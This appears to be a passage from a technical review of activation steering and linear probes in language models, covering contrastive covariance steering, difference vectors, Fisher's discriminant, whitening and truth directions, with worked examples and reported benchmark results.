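*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) compares two contrast classes in a more recent and much larger set of experiments. It introduces Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), which replaces the neutral class in an ordinary difference vector with the grand mean of many concepts, then projects the resulting vector onto a few selected directions.

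The method starts with texts for each concept. It averages the activations over each text and computes the class means μ_c and their grand mean m. For each class it then computes a scatter matrix,

S_c = Σ_c + δ_c δ_cᵀ, with δ_c = μ_c − m,

where Σ_c is the within-class covariance. For any direction u of length 1, u·S_c u is the average squared distance of the class's activations from the grand mean along u. It is large if the class varies a lot along u or if its mean is far from the grand mean.

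For a target concept t, CCS then forms

A_t = S_t − r · (average of S_c over the other classes),

where the weight r controls how strongly the method penalizes directions on which the other classes are spread out. The k leading eigenvectors of A_t are the k orthogonal directions with the highest values of u·A_t u. The steering vector is δ_t projected onto them, which removes every part of δ_t that lies outside these k directions. The researcher scales it to unit length and adds it at one layer, multiplied by a fraction α of the length of the activation being steered. A value of 0.5 therefore adds a vector half as long as the activation itself.

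Xenos and colleagues tested CCS in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct on four benchmarks:

- AxBench, which Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built to compare steering methods directly. It covers narrow concepts such as fishing, dog training and islands. Xenos and colleagues used 50 concepts with ten instructions each.
- A set of prompts for the "Big Five" personality traits.
- Seven basic emotions, such as anger and surprise, tested with neutral writing tasks.
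- TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers.

On AxBench, a language model rates each response from 0 to 2 on how strongly it shows the concept, how well it relates to the instruction and how fluent it is. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

CCS beat all six other activation-steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. It outscored the difference vector by 0.36 to 0.47 points on AxBench, where an unsteered model scores about 0.16. On the emotion benchmark, scored from 0 to 100, it raised the score from 61.9 to 80.1 in Qwen3-8B and from 78.9 to 89.4 in Gemma. The gains on personality traits were smaller, between 5 and 9 points.

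These leads combine the effects of the new reference and the projection. To separate these effects, Xenos and colleagues tested the difference vector and the grand-mean-centered vector with and without the projection, on AxBench only. The difference vector used AxBench's shared set of concept-free texts as its contrast class. Grand-mean vectors scored higher than difference vectors in all three models. Projection raised the scores of difference vectors by 0.28 to 0.36 points and those of grand-mean vectors by 0.17 to 0.19.

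The table below gives approximate AxBench scores. The scores for grand-mean vectors without projection are estimates, calculated by subtracting the reported gain from the tuned method's score, assuming both experiments used the same settings. The other scores are either reported or calculated from the reported gains.

| Model | Difference vector | Grand mean, no projection (estimate) | Grand mean, projection with k = 32, r = 1 | Grand mean, projection tuned per concept | Prompting |
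|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 | 0.59–0.61 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.41 | 0.67–0.69 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 1.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.48 | 0.65–0.67 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1.03 |

Changing the reference alone therefore seems to add between 0.17 and 0.30 points, at least as much as the projection adds afterwards. Neither change was enough to match prompting the model to incorporate the concept throughout its responses on this benchmark.

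A short calculation suggests why the neutral class did worse. For any concept k,

μ_k − μ_neutral = (μ_k − m) + (m − μ_neutral).

The second term is the same for every concept, so, like the offset, it takes up part of every steering vector's length but carries no information specific to the concept. It contains whatever the concept texts have in common that the neutral texts lack, such as a difference in style or subject. In the two-dimensional example, using the corpus mean (10, 0) as the neutral class gives difference vectors of (2, 1) for A and (2, −1) for B. The shared part, (2, 0), accounts for 80% of each vector's squared length.

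The scores fit this explanation. Projection helped the difference vectors more than the grand-mean vectors, narrowing the gap between them by 0.09 to 0.19 points. Grand-mean centering therefore probably removes some of the same things that projection removed from the difference vectors.

Xenos and colleagues also used the logit lens to find the tokens associated with their vectors for date-related programming in Qwen3-8B. The top tokens for the difference vector were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", which have nothing to do with dates. The top tokens for the CCS vector were pieces of date-handling code, including "=datetime" and ".strftime". This example shows the combined effect of the two changes.

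The shared component can be part of what a concept means. Subtracting the grand mean from the emotion vectors discussed earlier could weaken the vector for sadness if being emotional is part of being sad. The concepts in AxBench are so varied that they probably share little meaning. The separate test of the grand mean used only AxBench, so the advantage of subtracting it may not carry over to closely related concepts.

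Xenos and colleagues also varied the number of other concepts, using 20 target concepts and drawing the others at random from a separate pool of 470. With no other concepts, the only classes are the target and the neutral set, so δ_t is half the difference vector. Adding five to ten concepts improved the scores markedly. Scores peaked at 0.814 with 20 added concepts, barely above the 0.811 with ten, and fell with 50. A researcher therefore doesn't need a long list of concepts. However, the scatter matrices changed along with the grand mean in this experiment, so their effects can't be separated.

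### Confounds in the target texts

As in the earlier sports stories example, subtracting a corpus mean removes the offset but leaves whatever else the target texts share. Subtracting the grand mean does little better. Suppose most texts for one concept happen to be about cooking, while texts for the other concepts cover a normal range of subjects. The class mean then contains an excess cooking component, s, but the grand mean of C classes contains only s/C, which comes from the target class itself. Subtracting the grand mean leaves (1 − 1/C)s, which is nearly all of s when there are many concepts.

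Xenos and colleagues tested this by planting a confound in the data for ten AxBench concepts. They sorted the instructions into five topics and built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural topic proportions and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. They then measured how much of the planted topic ended up in each steering vector and how well the vectors steered.

The grand-mean vector's score fell 46%, from 0.565 with balanced data to 0.306 with skewed data. Its cosine with the topic direction was 0.849, so about 72% of its squared length pointed along the topic. CCS scored 0.543 on the skewed data, 88% of its score on the balanced data, and its vector had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic direction. For comparison, the researchers also used the topic labels to remove the topic direction from the grand-mean vector. That version scored 0.583, so CCS recovered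 most of the loss without using the topic labels.

CCS can remove the topic because texts for the other concepts also vary by topic, which gives those classes a large scatter along the topic direction. But the target texts are displaced from the grand mean along the same direction, which favors keeping it, so whether CCS removes the topic depends on the weight r. As a simplified example, let a text's position along the topic direction be 1 if it belongs to the planted topic and 0 otherwise, and suppose that 20% of the texts for other concepts and 90% of the target texts belong to it. With many classes, the grand mean is close to 0.2. The average squared distance from it is 0.2·0.8² + 0.8·0.2² = 0.16 for the other classes and 0.9·0.8² + 0.1·0.2² = 0.58 for the target.

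The value of u·A_t u for the topic direction is then 0.58 − 0.16r, which is positive until r reaches about 3.6. With r = 1, the projection could therefore keep the topic direction, since the method cannot distinguish a displacement caused by the topic from one caused by the concept. A larger r removes the topic but may also remove parts of the concept along which other classes vary. The right r depends on how skewed the data are, so researchers have to find it by testing how well the resulting vectors steer.

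### Tuning

Steering scores are sensitive to strength, so one vector can outscore another because researchers tuned its strength more carefully. Xenos and colleagues scaled every additive vector to unit length, added it with the same code, and tried the same eleven values of the strength α from 0 to 1. For each AxBench concept, they reported the score at the best α. They chose that α on the same prompts that produced the final score, so the results for all methods are somewhat optimistic.

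The same range of strengths may not suit all vectors equally well. In Llama, the best strength for the difference vector was 0.1, the smallest non-zero value, for 16 of the 50 AxBench concepts. For CCS, it was at least 0.3 for every concept except punctuation, where the best choice was not to steer. Increasing the difference vector's strength may have damaged the text before it introduced the concept. Another possibility is that some difference vectors would have worked better at a strength below 0.1, which testing smaller values would show.

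The tuning was less even in other respects. A difference vector or a plain grand-mean vector has only its strength to tune, but CCS also has the number of directions k and the weight r. Xenos and colleagues chose k and r separately for each concept, and the selected values of r ranged from 0 to 300. They used three-fold cross-validation, which chooses settings on two thirds of the evaluation prompts at a time, and kept the settings chosen most often. They therefore used every prompt both to choose the settings and to test them.

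In the table of scores, the projected vector with k = 32 and r = 1 for every concept scored 0.61, 0.67 and 0.70 in the three models, within about 0.05 points of the estimates for the grand-mean vector without projection. On AxBench, then, nearly all of the gain from projection seems to depend on tuning it for each concept. The weight r is the important setting, since tuning it alone with k fixed at 32 gave scores of 0.75 in Llama and 0.82 in Gemma, close to those of the fully tuned method. This agrees with the calculation for the planted topic, in which r = 1 was too small to remove the confound.

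This objection applies less to the grand mean's advantage over the neutral class, because neither vector has extra settings. On AxBench, the case for using the grand mean instead of a neutral class is therefore stronger than the case for projection.

Steering can also raise a concept rating while making the response worse, and AxBench's main score doesn't fully penalize this. When Xenos and colleagues counted only responses rated at least 1.5 out of 2 for fluency and relevance, the average gain over the unsteered model fell from 404% to 184% for CCS and from 143% to 67% for the difference vector. Only 32 of the 50 concepts passed this threshold for every method. CCS still had the larger gain, but the gap between the two methods narrowed.

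Twenty-three people rated 296 responses without knowing which method had produced them, and their ratings put the five conditions in the same order as the automated judge's. Both gave CCS a score of 1.01. The human raters and the judge agreed much less about individual responses, particularly on fluency, where the correlation was 0.194. The study included the difference vector and CCS but not the plain grand-mean vector, so it doesn't test the effect of the choice of reference alone.

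### Why difference vectors are unreliable

Difference vectors often fail even though the offset cancels in them. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested them on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behavior and opinions. They built each vector by averaging, over questions, the difference between the activation at the token of the answer that shows the behavior and the activation at the token of the answer that does not. They then varied the steering strength in Llama-2 7B Chat and Qwen-1.5 14B Chat and measured how the scores of the two answers changed.

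The effects varied widely from question to question, and in several datasets steering moved almost half of the questions in the wrong direction. Tan and colleagues randomized whether the answer showing the behavior was "A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No", so that the vector would not simply represent one of these tokens. But steering towards the behavior was still often easier when that answer was "Yes" than when it was "No". A balanced contrast class can keep an answer label out of the vector, but the model's response to the vector may still depend on the label.

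Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in Llama-2 7B Chat. Across 36 of these datasets, steering lowered the score of the intended answer relative to the other answer for about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. Subtracting a corpus mean from the activations first would not change any of these vectors, because the mean would cancel in every pair, so the failures must have a cause other than the lack of mean-centering.

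More data wouldn't have prevented the failures either, because it would have given nearly the same vectors. Braun and colleagues used 250 examples for each vector. Vectors from 5 to 30 examples varied a lot with the choice of examples, but with 200 to 500 examples, repeated samples gave vectors with cosines above 0.99.

Two measurements on the training data did predict success. First, Braun and colleagues computed the cosine between the steering vector and the activation difference for each pair of answers. Where these cosines were high, the vector had a larger effect and moved fewer questions the wrong way. Second, they projected the activations onto the line between the two class means. Steering worked better when activations for the two kinds of answer formed separate clusters there. Researchers can make both checks before steering, and the results help to distinguish a poor reference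 from a behavior that no single vector represents well. The longer study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that adding one vector is too simple for many behaviors. More flexible methods, such as affine steering, also multiply the activation by a matrix.

Difference vectors can also fail over a long conversation. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B toward five AxBench concepts in 20-turn conversations. With the difference vector, about half of the replies were on the concept throughout the conversation, but the share of fluent replies fell from 65% to 13% as the model began to repeat itself. With CCS, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell only from 93% to 80%. The two methods differed in their use of the grand mean, the projection and the chosen strength, so the experiment doesn't show that the reference caused the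 improvement.

A result from Braun and colleagues complicates choosing a reference by comparing angles. They built vectors for the same behaviors with seven kinds of training prompt, each giving a different way to construct the two classes whose means they subtracted. Some added the answer to the prompt, some put an instruction encouraging or discouraging the behavior before the question, and some gave worked examples. Vectors from the same questions but different prompt types had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, so some pairs were almost orthogonal. Yet no prompt type clearly steered better than the others, and datasets that were easy to steer with one type tended to be easy with the rest.

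## Whitening by activation covariance: the direction that reads a concept

Subtracting a mean sets the origin but not the inner product. For reading a concept from activations, a classical result in statistics determines the inner product if the two classes of text have the same covariance. The best linear probe is then the difference vector multiplied by the inverse of that covariance. In whitened coordinates, the best probe is the difference vector itself.

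### The best linear probe

Suppose that activations from texts with a concept follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ₁, that activations from texts without it follow one with mean μ₀, and that both distributions have covariance Σ. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at an activation x is

½(x − μ₀)·Σ⁻¹(x − μ₀) − ½(x − μ₁)·Σ⁻¹(x − μ₁) = d·Σ⁻¹x + constant,

where d = μ₁ − μ₀ is the difference vector. The terms that are quadratic in x cancel because the classes share Σ. This ratio contains all the evidence that x provides about the concept, so the best classifier applies a threshold to d·Σ⁻¹x. Its probe direction is

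w = Σ⁻¹d.

The statistician Ronald Fisher reached the same direction in 1936 by a route that doesn't require Gaussian distributions. He looked for the direction along which the class means are furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. This means maximizing the signal-to-noise ratio

SNR(w) = w·d / √(w·Σw),

where w·Σw is the variance of the probe's score within a class. The numerator equals (Σ^½w)·(Σ^(−½)d), and the denominator is the length of Σ^½w. Dividing one by the other leaves the length of Σ^(−½)d times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The ratio is therefore largest when they point the same way, which gives w = Σ⁻¹d up to a positive factor. Statisticians call this direction Fisher's discriminant, and the method linear discriminant analysis (LDA).

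A common measure of a probe is its AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, which is 0.5 at chance. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) show in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* that if the scores within each class are Gaussian, the AUROC equals Φ(SNR/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In that case, the probe with the highest SNR also has the highest AUROC.

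In whitened coordinates, the difference vector becomes Σ^(−½)d and the noise is equal in every direction, so the best probe points along the difference vector. Its score is (Σ^(−½)d)·(Σ^(−½)x) = d·Σ⁻¹x, the same as before. If Σ is a multiple of the identity, the probe direction and the difference vector point the same way without whitening (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*).

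### Reading A and shifting along A

In the two-dimensional example, the within-class covariance is diag(4, 1), and the shifts from the corpus mean are (2, 1) for concept A and (2, −1) for concept B. Suppose that texts without either concept have the corpus mean and the same covariance. The shifts are then difference vectors, and the probe directions are

w_A = (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1) and w_B = (0.5, −1).

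The cosine between A's probe direction and A's shift is 0.8, an angle of 37°. The probe gives less weight to the first coordinate because activations vary twice as much there, so a displacement of a given size is weaker evidence. This weighting raises the AUROC to 0.84 with (0.5, 1), from 0.80 with the shift (2, 1) as the probe direction.

Adding the two vectors to an activation has different effects on the probes:

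| Vector added | Change in A's probe score | Change in B's probe score |
|---|---|---|
| A's shift, (2, 1) | +2 | 0 |
| A's probe direction, (0.5, 1) | +1.25 | −0.75 |
| A's probe direction, scaled to match the shift's effect on A, (0.8, 1.6) | +2 | −1.2 |

Moving an activation in the direction that concept A shifts it does not change the output of B's probe, but moving it along A's probe direction lowers that output.

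In general, if s_A and s_B are the shifts for concepts A and B, the probe formula implies that adding s_A to an activation changes the score of B's probe by s_B·Σ⁻¹s_A, the activation-whitened inner product of the two shifts. Two concepts are therefore orthogonal after whitening exactly when shifting an activation along either one leaves the other's probe score unchanged.

Euclidean angles don't show this. The two difference vectors have a cosine of 0.6 and the two probe directions have a cosine of −0.6, so a researcher would call the concepts similar or partly opposed depending on which pair they compared.

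### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists had already separated the two kinds of direction. An electrode on the scalp records a mixture of signals from many parts of the brain, and a linear decoder combines the electrodes to recover one signal. The decoder's weights are called a filter, and the way the signal appears across the electrodes is called a pattern. Haufe and colleagues showed in 2014 that large weights don't show where a signal is, because a decoder also puts weight on electrodes that record only noise, in order to subtract it.

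*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a two-variable case. The first variable is the class label, +1 or −1, plus noise. The second is only noise, correlated with the noise in the first. With unit noise variances and a correlation of 0.8, for example, the difference vector is (2, 0) and Fisher's discriminant points along (1, −0.8). Subtracting 0.8 times the second variable cancels much of the noise in the first and raises the SNR from 2 to 3.3. The second variable gets a large weight although it contains no information about the class. Statisticians call it a suppressor variable.

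Haufe and colleagues also gave a formula for turning a filter into a pattern. It multiplies the weights by the covariance of the data and divides by the variance of the decoder's output. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* applies it to the weights of LDA decoders to find which areas of the cortex contributed to each decision. For Fisher's discriminant, the formula gives back the difference vector, up to a factor. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write the identity as

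Σ_total·Σ⁻¹d = (1 + π(1 − π) d·Σ⁻¹d) d,

where Σ_total is the covariance of all the activations and π is the share of texts with the concept. In the example, even the within-class covariance is enough: diag(4, 1) times (0.5, 1) is (2, 1). A researcher who has only a probe can therefore estimate the shift behind it by multiplying its weights by the covariance of the activations. The estimate is only as good as the probe's agreement with Fisher's discriminant.

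Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, draw the same distinction in a theory of language models. They write an activation as a sum z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the text and aᵢ is its representation vector. A separate probe vector bᵢ reads feature i. Its score is the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over all features j, so it recovers zᵢ if bᵢ·aᵢ is close to 1 and bᵢ·aⱼ is close to 0 for every other feature. The representation vectors don't have to be orthogonal to each other. In their example, the vectors for "cat" and "happy" are at an oblique angle, but the probes still separate the two features perfectly because each probe is orthogonal to the other feature's representation vector.

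Concepts A and B are in this position. Halving their probe directions gives (0.25, 0.5) for A and (0.25, −0.5) for B. Each halved direction has a dot product of 1 with its own concept's shift and 0 with the other's.

Garg and colleagues also construct an extreme case. They add one long common component to every representation vector and a different one, nearly orthogonal to the first, to every probe vector. All the representation vectors then point in almost the same direction, as raw class means do when the offset is large. Each feature's representation and probe vectors are nearly orthogonal, yet the probes still work. A cosine of about 0.01 between a feature's two vectors requires both to be about ten times as long as they would be without the added components. If all the vectors have length close to 1, each feature's two vectors must nearly coincide, and the vectors of different features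 must be nearly orthogonal. Good probes for two concepts are therefore weak evidence about the Euclidean angle between their shifts unless the lengths of the vectors are known.

### Marks and Tegmark's truth directions

A well-known use of these ideas in language models is *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which studies whether models represent the truth of a statement as a direction. Marks and Tegmark built datasets of simple statements that are plainly true or false, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", translations of Spanish words, and comparisons of two numbers, and added negated and reversed versions. They studied Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

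To find where the models store this information, they ran a model on a false statement and replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a true statement. Replacing activations at the final word and closing punctuation made the model more likely to label the statement true. They took activations from the punctuation token, at layer 15 in the 13B model.

*The Geometry of Truth* argues that logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, can miss the direction that represents truth when the texts also vary in another feature whose direction isn't orthogonal to it. Suppose truth shifts an activation by (1, 0), another feature adds a multiple of (1, 1) that varies between texts with variance 4, and every direction also has noise of variance 1. The within-class covariance then has 5 on its diagonal and 4 elsewhere, and the best probe points along (5, −4). Adding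 one unit of the other feature changes this probe's output by 1, while a change from false to true changes it by 5. A probe along (1, 0) would respond equally to both. The (5, −4) probe therefore separates true from false texts better, but truth still moves activations along (1, 0).

Marks and Tegmark's alternative, the mass-mean probe, keeps the two directions separate. It uses the difference vector θ as its candidate for the truth direction and scores a statement with θ·x. When the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, it scores them with θ·Σ⁻¹x instead, where Σ is the within-class covariance. This is Fisher's discriminant, and Marks and Tegmark note that it is equivalent to whitening the activations and projecting them onto the whitened θ. They also prove that, for Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, logistic regression with unlimited data finds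 the direction Σ⁻¹θ. When the data are limited and a plane separates the classes perfectly, logistic regression instead approaches the plane with the widest margin.

Mass-mean probes transferred to other datasets about as well as logistic regression in the two larger models (13B and 70B), but less well in the smallest. In these larger models, probes trained on number comparisons classified Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy under every method tested. Training on statements together with their opposites usually improved transfer. In the 13B model, for instance, true and false statements separate in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", so a probe trained on only one of these datasets can pick up something other than truth. Probes trained to separate likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable.

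These transfer results provide little evidence about whether the covariance helps, because Marks and Tegmark used Σ⁻¹ only when the training and test statements came from the same dataset. Across datasets they used the plain difference vector, assuming that one dataset's covariance may not suit another.

Their last experiment tested whether the directions affect the model's answers. They showed a model two labelled translations, then a third statement to label TRUE or FALSE. They added the vector to the activations at the end of a false statement and measured how far the answer moved towards the one the model gives for true statements. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones.

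| Source of the direction | Logistic regression, 13B | Difference vector, 13B | Logistic regression, 70B | Difference vector, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

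The difference vector was better in every row. Subtracting the vectors from true statements gave a similar result in the 13B model. In the 70B model, both methods scored at least 0.89 with every truth dataset, and logistic regression scored slightly higher with the two city datasets.

However, the vectors differed in length as well as direction. Marks and Tegmark scaled each one so that adding it moved the average false statement to the score of the average true statement, as measured by that vector's own probe. For the mass-mean probe, this gives the difference vector d. For a probe with weights w, it gives a vector whose length is ‖d‖ times the cosine between w and d, so a probe at a cosine of 0.2 would give a vector a fifth as long as d. Part of the difference vector's advantage may therefore come from its greater length.

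In the last row, the direction for likely text moved the 13B model's answers almost as far as the direction from city statements did, even though it was a poor guide to truth in several datasets. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the effect was large because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish dataset they used for the test. If so, a large effect on the answers doesn't show that a vector represents truth.

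### Later tests of probes

Later results support Marks and Tegmark's caution about applying a covariance from one dataset to another. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares logistic regression with difference-of-means probes for medical facts in four models. The probes are trained on textbook-style text and tested on the same kinds of facts in other styles. The average AUROC was 0.721 for logistic regression and 0.724 for the difference of means, but on clinical notes in telegraphic shorthand, the difference of means was better in all four models, by 0.07 on average. The paper's explanation is that logistic regression probably overfits to textbook prose. A probe that exploits correlations in its training texts can do worse when those correlations change.

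A difference vector can also be long and still be useless for reading a concept. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) shows this for periodic patterns in the vectors that language models assign to numbers, such as a difference between even and odd numbers. In an LSTM, an older type of neural network, these patterns were clear at periods of 2, 5 and 10, but probes could not recover a number's remainder above chance. The strength of the pattern depends on the distance between the class means, while probe accuracy depends on that distance relative to the variance within each class. Pattern strength and probe accuracy can therefore differ greatly when some directions vary much more than others.

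The covariance matters most clearly when researchers compare two probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports Euclidean cosines near zero between most pairs of truth probes from different domains, but pairs with equally small cosines could differ widely in how well one probe worked on the other's domain. A probe trained on definitions classified empirical statements as true or false with an AUROC of 0.99, while the AUROC for another pair was only 0.60.

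Ying and colleagues instead compare probe directions u and v with u·Σv, normalized to give a cosine. They use Σ rather than Σ⁻¹ because whitening multiplies activations by Σ^−½, so it must multiply probe weights by Σ^½ to leave the scores unchanged. Since u·Σv is the covariance between the two probes' scores, the normalized version is their correlation. For w_A and w_B in the example, this correlation is 0, which agrees with the whitened shifts. Using Σ⁻¹ would wrongly give −0.88.

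One study trained probes on 24 datasets covering truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, using three models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each pair of datasets, it computed the cosine between the probe from the first and a reference probe from the second, weighted by the activation covariance of the second. This weighted cosine explained 94% to 99% of the variation in how well the first probe performed on the second dataset, while the Euclidean cosine explained 6% to 72%.

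Some of this agreement follows from the math. If the reference is Fisher's discriminant for the second dataset, both the weighted cosine and the AUROC rise with the first probe's SNR there. The method also needs labelled examples from the second dataset, which a researcher could use to measure the AUROC directly. It is more useful for diagnosing the near-zero Euclidean cosines, which came mostly from directions that had almost no effect on the scores because the activations hardly vary along them. The result also depends on the type of reference probe. When the reference was a difference vector, the explained variation on the truthfulness data fell from 98% to 79%.

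### Within-class or total covariance

For a single concept, it makes no difference to the probe's direction whether a researcher inverts the within-class covariance Σ or the total covariance of the same texts. The total covariance adds the separation between the two class means, Σ_total = Σ + c·ddᵀ with c = π(1 − π). The Sherman–Morrison formula for the inverse of such a sum gives

Σ_total⁻¹d = Σ⁻¹d / (1 + c d·Σ⁻¹d),

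which is the same vector multiplied by a positive number.

The choice between total and within-class covariance affects the angles between concepts. Suppose we pool equal numbers of texts for A and B, whose means differ by (0, 2). The total covariance is then the within-class covariance, diag(4, 1), plus diag(0, 1), or diag(4, 2). Under the total covariance, the whitened cosine between the shifts (2, 1) and (2, −1) is (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 0.33, an angle of about 71°. Under the within-class covariance, the cosine is 0. Whitening with the total covariance counts the separation between A and B as noise, so it gives less weight to the coordinate that distinguishes them.

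The choice of covariance also affects comparisons between probes. Ying and colleagues found that, on their truthfulness data, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC with the total covariance but 83% with the within-class covariance. The within-class version is proportional to the SNR, which keeps growing after the AUROC levels off near 1, whereas the total-covariance version levels off too.

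### Too few samples

A covariance estimated from fewer texts than there are dimensions has no inverse. With 250 texts in each of two classes, the within-class deviations span at most 498 directions. Qwen2.5-7B's activations have 3,584 coordinates, so the estimated variance is zero in more than 3,000 directions, although the true variance is not.

The usual remedy is to add a multiple of the identity before inverting. Sadeghi and Becker use the family

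w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹d.

When λ is very large, the covariance hardly matters and w_λ points along d. As λ shrinks, directions of low variance gain weight. If Σ is singular, the direction of w_λ approaches the part of d orthogonal to the span of the within-class deviations as λ approaches zero, rather than Fisher's discriminant. A probe along this limiting direction gives every training text in a class the same score, but this happens only because the sample is small and will not hold on new texts.

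The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the variance, so Sadeghi and Becker express λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate. τ was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. Setting λ = 1 would therefore outweigh most of the covariance in Llama and have almost no effect on most directions in Gemma.

Shrinkage, a closely related method, replaces Σ with (1 − ρ)Σ + ρτI, a weighted average of the estimated covariance and one with equal variance in every direction. The resulting probe direction is w_λ with λ = ρτ/(1 − ρ), so the two methods produce the same family of directions. The Ledoit–Wolf estimator chooses ρ from the data. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) uses this estimator in an LDA probe that distinguishes human writing from a model's using activations averaged over each text.

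### Amplified noise

Even with an exact covariance, the estimated means would contain sampling error. Whitening gives every direction a variance of 1, including thousands that may have nothing to do with the concept. The error in the mean of n texts therefore has variance 1/n in each whitened coordinate, and the error in the difference between two such means has variance 2/n. In D dimensions, the squared length of this second error is about 2D/n, which is 28.7 for 3,584 dimensions and 250 texts per class.

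Suppose the two classes are three standard deviations apart along the best direction, enough for a probe to reach 93% accuracy. The true whitened difference vector then has a squared length of 9, compared with 28.7 for the error. If a researcher estimated the vector twice from separate samples, the cosine between the estimates would be about 9/(9 + 28.7) = 0.24, so two estimates of the same concept can be 76° apart after whitening.

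Without whitening, estimates can be far more stable, because the error is mostly in the few directions of highest variance. The unwhitened steering vectors of Braun and colleagues barely changed between large samples, though they were averages of differences between matched answers, which also cancels some of the noise. Before interpreting a whitened cosine near zero, a researcher should split the data in half and check that both halves give similar whitened vectors for the same concept.

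Discarding the low-variance directions is another way to limit the noise. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) does this to detect responses that break an organization's rules, such as a limit on the discounts a sales assistant may offer. The method estimates the mean and covariance of activations from responses that follow the rules, keeps the 15 directions of highest variance, and whitens within them. It then scores a new response by its distance from the mean, without using a probe direction, and counts a response too far away as a violation.

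Rachmil and colleagues measured an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 78.4% for the detector with Qwen3-8B on a benchmark of 12 categories of rules. Logistic probes on the same model and examples scored 63.8% with a single probe for all categories and 44.7% with a separate probe for each. A detector can work with a covariance computed only from rule-following responses when there are too few violations to train a good probe.

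The detector, which kept only 15 directions, scored 82.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, while the distance computed from the full covariance scored 67.2%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 74.3% and 65.8%. Each category had at most 80 examples for estimating the covariance, too few to determine all the variances that the full version relied on. The result shows that high-variance directions are easier to estimate from so few examples, but not that they carry the most information about rule-breaking.

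The F1 score also depended on which texts Rachmil and colleagues pooled to estimate the covariance. One covariance for all 12 categories gave 67%, a separate one for each category gave 75%, and one for each of four groups of related categories gave 82%. This is probably because pooling everything mixes texts with different covariances, while splitting too finely leaves too few examples for each estimate.

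## Whether steering should use the covariance too

A researcher could steer a model towards a concept by adding either the probe direction Σ⁻¹d or the difference vector d, which doesn't use the covariance, to the activations. She could also use an affine map, which multiplies each activation by a matrix before adding a vector, so it can change the covariance of the activations as well as their mean.

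*Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), a study of a neural network for particle physics, describes both the difference vector and Fisher's discriminant as maximizing (ξ·d)², the squared distance between the class means along a direction ξ, relative to a penalty. The penalty is the squared length ξ·ξ for the difference vector and the variance along ξ, ξ·Σξ, for Fisher's discriminant. Neither formula includes the model's output after steering, so the formulas alone don't determine which vector is better for steering.

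### Two ways to measure a small edit

Suppose we want to raise the score of the probe w = Σ⁻¹d by c while changing the activation as little as possible. The vector v that we add must satisfy w·v = c, and the v with the smallest Euclidean length that does so points along w.

We could instead measure v by its whitened length, √(v·Σ⁻¹v), which expresses distance in standard deviations. For a given change in w·v, this length is smallest when Σ⁻¹v is proportional to w, so v is proportional to Σw, which is d. The difference vector is therefore the smallest edit by this measure.

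In the two-dimensional example, adding either A's shift, (2, 1), or the scaled probe direction, (0.8, 1.6), raises the score of A's probe by 2. The step along the probe direction is shorter (1.79 versus 2.24), but it moves the activation by more standard deviations (1.65 versus 1.41).

The probe direction and the difference vector differ more when activations vary much less along some directions than others. Suppose a concept shifts activations by (1, 0.1), and the variances of the two coordinates are 1 and 0.001. The probe direction is then (1, 100). A step of length 1 along it moves the second coordinate by about 32 standard deviations, while a step of length 1 along the difference vector moves it by about 3. The later layers have probably never processed activations 32 standard deviations from the mean, so their response is hard to predict.

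The argument for steering with the probe direction also assumes that the later layers detect the concept with roughly the same weights as the probe. That is doubtful, because some of a probe's weights may only cancel noise.

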